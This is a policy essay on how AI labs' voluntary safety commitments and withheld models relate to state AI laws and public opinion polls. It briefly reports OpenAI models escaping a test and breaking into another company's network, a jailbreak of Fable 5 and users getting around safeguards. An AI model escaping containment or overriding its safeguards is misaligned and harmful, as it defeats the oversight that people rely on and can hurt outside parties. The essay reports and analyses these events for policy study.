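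One critic who replied to Christiano predicted that the public would hear "responsible scaling" and conclude that pressing ahead was as safe as it could be. Another called the frameworks a route to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. Christiano partly agreed, saying the name would be harmful if it gave people a false sense of security.

Christiano and Campos could both be right, because Christiano's prediction was mainly about whether a law would pass and Campos's was mainly about what it would contain. Frameworks might make a law both more likely and weaker.

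### Two uses of the same promises in California

The first big test was SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to test whether those models could cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

Business groups and OpenAI cited the White House commitments in arguing against California's SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that many members of its coalition had signed them, as part of a case for a national approach. OpenAI (2024) listed them in its letter opposing the bill, alongside President Biden's executive order on AI and several international declarations. After the bill passed, a coalition that included the technology trade association CCIA (2024) cited its members'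 support for the commitments when it asked the governor for a veto. The coalition said it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on new federal standards.

These opponents cited the voluntary commitments to suggest that someone was already working on the problem at the proper level of government, though none claimed that the commitments had solved it. They put more effort into arguments about legal liability, competition with China and harm to smaller companies. The commitments gave these groups a respectable reason to oppose a bill they would probably have opposed anyway.

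Wiener used the same promises to present the bill as modest. In a reply to OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he wrote that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing". When several House Democrats objected to the bill, its supporters answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that many of the top labs had already agreed to the kind of testing the critics implied was not yet possible.

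This was a fair point about testing, but the bill also made companies liable in court for harm, which they had not agreed to by promising to look for dangers. The Chamber's alert objected to that liability, to a rule that operators of computing clusters identify their customers, and to a requirement that developers build in a way to shut down fully in an emergency. The White House commitments provided no evidence that those parts of the bill were workable.

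Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. It's therefore hard to attribute the veto to the companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener's view of those commitments changed with the circumstances. After the veto, Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quoted him as saying that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

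When AI companies make a voluntary commitment, it suggests that they can do what they promised, and the fact that nobody can enforce it is a reason for a law. A bill's sponsor can therefore cite the commitment whether or not companies keep it, while opponents need people to believe that companies are keeping it.

### From promises to statutes

Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the liability provisions. *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, said the new bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

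Legislators put the same reasoning into the act. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is close to Christiano's prediction that existing practice would help justify a mandate.

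SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also prohibits them from making misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Like the FTC's power over websites' privacy policies, the law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises.

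Campos's prediction also looks fairly accurate here. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. SB 53 does require the company to have a framework describing how it reduces such risks, and to follow it. But the company sets the standard and can lower it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

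Anthropic welcomed SB 53 for ensuring that labs couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly", though labs can still abandon them openly. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Keeping the two separate lets a lab promise more than the law requires without making the extra promises legally binding.

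The law may most affect companies that had promised less. Lawfare observed that it formalizes what a few developers such as Anthropic already did, but compels openness from those that had lagged behind, such as Elon Musk's xAI. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it argued that without a mandate, competition could push labs to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs.

SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, which fits the idea that voluntary action helps a law that requires the same practice more than it helps a much stricter one. But the two bills differed in many other ways. SB 53 created no new liability for harm, followed recommendations the governor had asked for, and came after another year of rapid progress in AI.

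New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. State assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. But Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found some of the act's key definitions too broad or unclear.

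In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The version that became law keeps some additions to the SB 53 language. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new enforcement office within the state's financial regulator, which developers will fund through fees.

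Illinois then went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. The law borrows heavily from both earlier laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of both the audits and the state's framework requirement.

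| What companies had promised | What state laws require | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| To publish safety frameworks (Seoul) | Publish a framework and follow it (California, New York, Illinois) | Fines for breaking it |
| To report on major new models (White House) | Summarize risk assessments for each new model (California) | Covers developers that never signed |
| To share information about dangers with governments (White House) | Report critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | A definition and a deadline |
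| To let outsiders test models (White House) | Pass an annual independent compliance audit (Illinois) | A regular check that the company can't skip |
| Nothing comparable | Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | A new duty |

According to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, auditors will verify whether labs meet their own safety commitments. A lab with an undemanding safety framework could therefore pass. The same weakness may explain why outside certification did so little in the chemical industry.

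The fines are also small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

Illinois is evidence against the fear that a weak first law would block stronger ones. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* notes that technology companies had fought such audits elsewhere as too burdensome. Less than a year later, Illinois passed a bill that requires audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, although trade groups criticized it.

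### Signing a code instead of obeying a state law

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which already binds them. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, still has to obey the act.

The code is also stricter than the American laws on the most important point, whether a company may release a dangerous model. Signatories must assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it in the EU, and may release it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The code therefore contains a version of the Seoul promise not to deploy a system that is too dangerous, while SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit such a release. The EU can also fine companies up to 3 percent of their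 worldwide turnover, a power that took effect for the most capable models in August 2026.

In August 2025, people on both sides of the American debate cited the companies' decision to sign the European code. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on behalf of OpenAI, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ten days later, Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that if Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI could accept Europe's rules, they could hardly call New York's impossible.

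OpenAI's request is the clearest case of a lab offering voluntary commitments in place of state law. As worded, it would let a company satisfy state law by signing a commitment, whether or not the company then kept it. The European code is backed by a law, but nothing comparable would have made a company keep a testing agreement with the American government.

SB 53 includes a much narrower version of this idea, though it's unclear whether the letter influenced it. California may let companies follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A company that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard has broken California's law.

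The federal government continued to rely on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period was originally 90 days and was shortened after lobbying. Companies evidently expected even a voluntary request to constrain them. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, so the voluntary system did not prevent compulsion.

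### How well the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of those commitments. It graded the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two people separately answered every question for each company, agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

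The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 criteria, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 percent and Microsoft 73 percent, while Apple met only four criteria, or 13 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined that September. Evidently, the later signatories made the pledge look broader but did less to fulfill it.

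These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and counted missing information as failure. That matters most for the security of model weights, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, and the average was 17 percent. The grading was generous in other ways. Half of the companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and sound because they didn't make models that produce any. The study also couldn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since many companies might have tested their models anyway.

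Labs have also changed promises rather than broken them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Campos had criticized this kind of exception in 2023, arguing that every lab considers itself one of the responsible ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its original policy, which was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It explained that stopping alone made little sense while others continued. SB 53 was already in force but didn't prevent the change, because that policy wasn't part of Anthropic's legal compliance document.

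Some legislators used failures like these to argue for regulation. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, by Bores, begins its case for a law with the claim that labs had failed to meet voluntary commitments and had undercut each other on safety. The findings of SB 53 contain a milder version of the same complaint. But Bores was already sponsoring a bill, and Wiener had introduced SB 1047 before the Seoul commitments existed. As with the German test of social networks, a record of failure seems to have helped people who already wanted a law more than it created new supporters.

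A broken promise can also lead to pressure on the company rather than for regulation. In an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. They mainly asked Google to keep its word. No published poll appears to have compared public support for regulation before and after a lab weakened its framework, and few voters are likely to have noticed either revision.

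### The labs' own proposals in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory technical testing and audits of the most capable models. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, he also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. That is much stricter than any of the state laws.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according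 to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

OpenAI proposed limits that labs would agree among themselves. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested evolving caps on how far AI may exceed human ability, with a lab having to show adequate safeguards before it could pass each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure was perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

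perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Here *N* is the number of words in a test passage, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

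Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A cap would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

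People disagree about why labs make such proposals. Anthropic says it makes its own because it believes that the risks are serious and that a lab can't safely hold back alone. Its support for the Illinois audits is some evidence that it is sincere, because the audits will cost it money and expose its mistakes.

Others think the labs' proposals are strategic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who wants far stricter rules than Sacks does, also distrusts the labs' proposals and told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". The gap between Amodei's June call and the October draft supports this reading, although Anthropic may have been writing a bill it thought Congress could pass. OpenAI's proposal invites similar suspicion because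 Brockman was a founding donor to a political group that campaigned against Bores over the RAISE Act.

A company can support binding rules out of both concern for the public and self-interest. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that a mandate would protect the public and keep careful labs from losing ground to careless ones, which is roughly the position of the leading firm in Denicolò's model. A minority of respondents in Verasight's June survey thought both motives were behind the industry's proposals.

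A lab's requests may affect public demand for regulation more than its motives do. In June, Amodei called on the government to take a power it didn't have, so anyone he persuaded would want a stricter law. Limits that labs set for themselves could make a law seem less urgent, particularly if every leading lab joined. But they could also make a law seem more urgent, since Altman and Brockman were telling the public that AI might soon exceed human ability by enough to need a limit.

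## Publicized decisions to withhold AI models

OpenAI was probably the first prominent lab to publicly withhold a language model on safety grounds. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released only a version with 117 million, and withheld the training data and code. It feared people would use the larger model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

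Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model and spreading fear while making the work harder for others to reproduce. In August 2019, two graduate students from Brown University released a model of the same size, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

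OpenAI had suggested that governments track AI's effects on society more systematically. Its policy director, Jack Clark, testified to a House committee in June 2019, but the hearing covered all kinds of faked media. A doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had done more than GPT-2 to make that subject urgent. Congress passed no rules for language models, but this is weak evidence for substitution because no such law had been close to passing.

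### Claude Mythos Preview

Clark, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, which in 2026 withheld a model on much stronger evidence of danger. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

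Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone hostile had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

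Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic didn't ask for a law in the announcement, although it wrote that governments had an essential role in assessing and reducing the risks. That makes the announcement a somewhat cleaner example of self-restraint than the company's later six-week training delay, which came with a call for a mandate. The separation between restraint and calls for regulation ended in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models.

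### Danger, publicity or a shortage of computing power

A lab that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises the product's power. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling. Someone who remembered GPT-2 could reasonably suspect that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview was a publicity stunt.

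Security experts disagreed about how unusual Mythos was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time justified the delay. In June more than 50 security leaders signed a letter arguing that rivals such as the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 were about as good as Anthropic's models at finding and exploiting flaws. But one signatory, Joshua Saxe, told Reuters (via the Miami Herald) that Mythos was "almost definitely the best model right now" for finding security bugs, though only an incremental advance.

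The letter came two months after the announcement, and rivals may have caught up by then. The flaws Anthropic described are better evidence than anyone's opinion, because the maintainers of the affected software confirmed and patched them. Anthropic therefore had something real to withhold, though it may also have wanted publicity.

Scarce computing power is another possible explanation. Serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips, and a lab without enough of them might prefer to cite safety as its reason for withholding the model. The price of Mythos Preview fits this explanation, since once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $125 for each million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model wrote.

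Still, Anthropic released a public model built on Mythos nine weeks later, so any shortage was brief. The new model also came with new safeguards, which fits the safety explanation. Both reasons could have influenced the decision, and an outsider can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave to each.

### Reassurance about the lab, alarm about the technology

Unlike the labs' promise in Seoul, Anthropic's announcement was about a model that already existed, and it gave examples of what the model could break into. People who believed the announcement therefore had a reason to think better of Anthropic and worse of the technology. Anthropic also said that other developers would probably soon have models with the same abilities.

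The reassurance will probably fade before the danger does. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download and run, are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If so, Anthropic's decision gave defenders less than a year to prepare. After that, Anthropic can't reduce the danger by withholding its own model.

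That supports Just Security's argument that the public needs a law in case the next lab is less careful. If that lab published a model's weights, no one could take the model back. The essay proposed that regulators test powerful models before release and have the power to pause a launch. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, and it would be even stronger if the company had really withheld its model because it was short of chips, since the public would then have been protected by luck.

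The argument depends on a regulator making better decisions than the labs would. Responding to the same events, the Stimson Center accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warned that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. It wanted the government to spend more on repairing and protecting software instead. So someone can find Mythos alarming and still not want stricter rules for AI labs.

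### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on 9 June. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to an older, weaker model and told the user. It also passed on requests that looked like attempts to train a smaller model on Fable's answers, but without telling anyone. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and on 11 June Anthropic apologized and made that safeguard visible too.

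The next day Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

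Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had overreacted. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no lab could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost every new release.

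Some security experts agreed. One of them, Moussouris, pointed out in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that any fix would also make the model less useful to defenders. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models.

In April, Just Security wrote that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. The June order showed that the US government could stop a release, at least for a while, with export controls designed for other purposes. That could make a new law seem less necessary, because officials already had a way to act, or more necessary, because they had used that power suddenly and without explaining their evidence.

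Self-restraint also became harder to recognize. In late June OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. This resembled Anthropic's choice in April, but Chatham House reports that the US government had asked for the limited release. The government had shut down a competitor's model two weeks before the release, so OpenAI may simply have been obeying.

### What officials did

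In March 2026 the Trump administration published a policy framework meant to discourage Congress from overseeing advanced AI and to override state laws. On 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, the president signed the order asking labs to submit new models for testing. The Stimson Center credits Mythos with this change, and the timing fits. However, the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk, so officials may have wanted more control over Anthropic as well as more safety.

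Even after the change, officials at first relied on the labs' restraint. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, the White House hoped to fix as many flaws as possible in the months before adversaries had similar models, and the labs carried out that plan by limiting releases. The White House reportedly changed its mind after unauthorized people gained access to restricted models and users found ways around the safeguards in public ones.

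If that account is right, restraint at first took the place of a government order, and officials issued one when the restraint seemed to fail. Germany's government had reacted similarly when social networks missed their targets for deleting illegal posts. But the German parliament passed a law covering every large platform, while the Commerce Department's order applied to one company and lasted 18 days.

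The clearest request for a law came in August, when five Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework for evaluating advanced models (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They cited the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's network.

The senators didn't mention Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. They wanted a law partly because the government had been, in their words, "ad hoc and unpredictable", which they feared would drive customers toward Chinese models. They asked nine questions, including which officials decide, what evidence those officials need and how a company can appeal. Anthropic had similarly written on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent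 process set out in law.

The senators demanded binding regulation, but the labs' self-restraint didn't clearly cause that demand. They were reacting to a dangerous accident and to a clumsy use of government power, and they also wanted a law that would bind officials as well as labs.

The White House's secrecy about its framework for advanced AI models gave critics another reason to want public rules. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the administration shared the framework only with participating companies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a lab that withholds or releases a model is meeting a demanding standard.

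### Polls before and after April 2026

If people drew conclusions like these, polls that repeated the same questions might show it. The best such comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Both surveys included 1,241 of the same people, and the last column of the table shows how their answers changed.

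| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in the same people, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

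The share of people who thought the government had done too little rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. A fall of more than a fraction of a point is unlikely, so Anthropic's restraint didn't cause a broad loss of interest in regulation. There is no sign of growing alarm either, since slightly fewer people expected AI to harm the country. The survey was able to detect shifts in opinion, since it found a large one on data centers.

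The wording may hide some of the change in demand. People were judging what the government had done so far, and by mid-June it had issued an executive order and shut down two models. Someone who wanted as much regulation as before might have switched from "too little" to "about the right amount". Demand may have risen by more than three points, although few people probably knew about the order.

Support for regulation also had limited room to grow because about three quarters of adults already wanted more of it. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April, days before the announcement. Forty-eight percent wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27 percent somewhat more, while only 4 percent wanted less regulation.

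Other polls show attitudes toward AI worsening over a longer period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, while the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. We would expect the opposite if Anthropic's restraint had made people more confident in companies generally, though "businesses" includes banks and employers as well as AI labs.

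Much of this decline may have come before Mythos. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026. Anyone comparing a 2025 poll with one from summer 2026 could easily attribute a trend that was already under way to Mythos.

Demand for regulation seems to have been steadier than feelings about AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that majorities of voters preferred stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, even if they put American companies at a disadvantage. The questions differed slightly between the two dates, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

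Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* suggests one reason for this steadiness. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Republicans with confidence in AI to act in the public interest rose from 45 to 56 percent, while the Democratic share fell from 56 to 44 percent. Yet in the 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 57 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats wanted strict regulation. The parties differed by 12 points in confidence but only 5 points in support for strict regulation. If that pattern holds more generally, a lab would have to change people's confidence in AI a great deal to have much effect on their demand for regulation.

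### How many people noticed

A withholding decision can directly affect only the people who hear about it, and probably no more than about half of Americans did. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted within a week of the Fable suspension, found that 51 percent had heard of Claude and 90 percent had heard of ChatGPT. A Caltech survey of registered voters found that 47 percent were aware of Anthropic and 74 percent were aware of OpenAI. Some people may have heard that a company was holding back a dangerous AI without remembering which company, but others will know Claude only as a chatbot.

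Awareness of AI in general did not rise after the announcement either. In Annenberg's surveys, 78 percent of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI beforehand and 76 percent afterwards.

This makes it much harder to find an effect in a national poll. If only people who noticed the episode changed their minds, then

change in the poll = share who noticed × average change among them.

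Annenberg's range for the regulation question implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 5.3 points. If half the public noticed the news, opinion among those people would have had to move by almost 11 points to produce a shift that large. Support fell by about that much among the general public in the original experiments on industry-wide action. The rise in the Walmart experiment was less than half as large. The Annenberg result is therefore compatible with a moderate effect in either direction among people who followed the news.

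Anthropic plans to repeat its late-2025 poll of 51,993 Americans. If the second round is the same size and asks the same questions, it could detect a change of about one percentage point, but it couldn't show that Mythos caused the change.

Too much else happened in those months to isolate the effect of what Anthropic did in April. The second Annenberg survey began four days after the government ordered the suspension, so its respondents may have been reacting to that order instead. Data centers had also become an issue in major election campaigns, and a small rise in demand for regulation could easily have come from anger about them. Even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

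Later polls are also harder to interpret because of the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that breaches of this kind led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults said in September that AI was developing too quickly, and many may have had accidents like that in mind. The poll of 2,140 people ended on 28 September, the day before the White House accord, so repeating its questions would give a useful before-and-after comparison for the accord, though not for Mythos.

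### A discovery that two rivals withheld

The joint statement of 5 December involved a different kind of withholding. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They announced that the weaknesses existed, but not how to exploit them or exactly when they had found them. They also tightened security around their most capable models and increased safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

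Withholding a method of breaking encryption was less unusual than withholding a finished product, because security researchers often keep a flaw secret until others have had time to fix it. It also cost the two labs less, since they can't sell such a method as they could have sold Mythos Preview. By the logic of costly signals, the public therefore learned less about how responsible the labs were. It did learn that fierce competitors could agree to stay silent, which it couldn't have learned from one company's restraint.

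The secrecy didn't prevent alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly contradictory warnings. On Monday Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency, which had heard privately from AI labs, urged organizations to upgrade their encryption faster, while the government denied any immediate and widespread threat in a separate statement. Bitcoin's price plunged. By Saturday a US official was reassuring the public that "People don't need to hoard food."

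The labs and the government issued their statements together to calm people. Withholding the details made that harder because outsiders couldn't judge the danger themselves. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could at least publish the flaws that software makers had already fixed. Replacing the cryptography used across the internet takes much longer, and even Anthropic and OpenAI didn't expect to finish upgrading their own systems until the first half of 2027.

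Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the occasion to defend the voluntary approach. He said it was critical for the labs to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", and called their cooperation with the government essential to national security. He was presenting self-restraint as evidence that an existing voluntary commitment was working, and this kind of argument might lead policymakers to start accepting self-restraint as a substitute for regulation. A critic could reply that the two companies themselves had pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research.

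No poll had measured the public's reaction by the day of the announcement. Even if people became more worried, they might want a different kind of law from the one the Mythos case suggested. A regulator with the power to block releases would have had nothing to block, because both labs made their discoveries with models they hadn't released. In June, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told Axios that the government should pay less attention to release dates and regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every three months.
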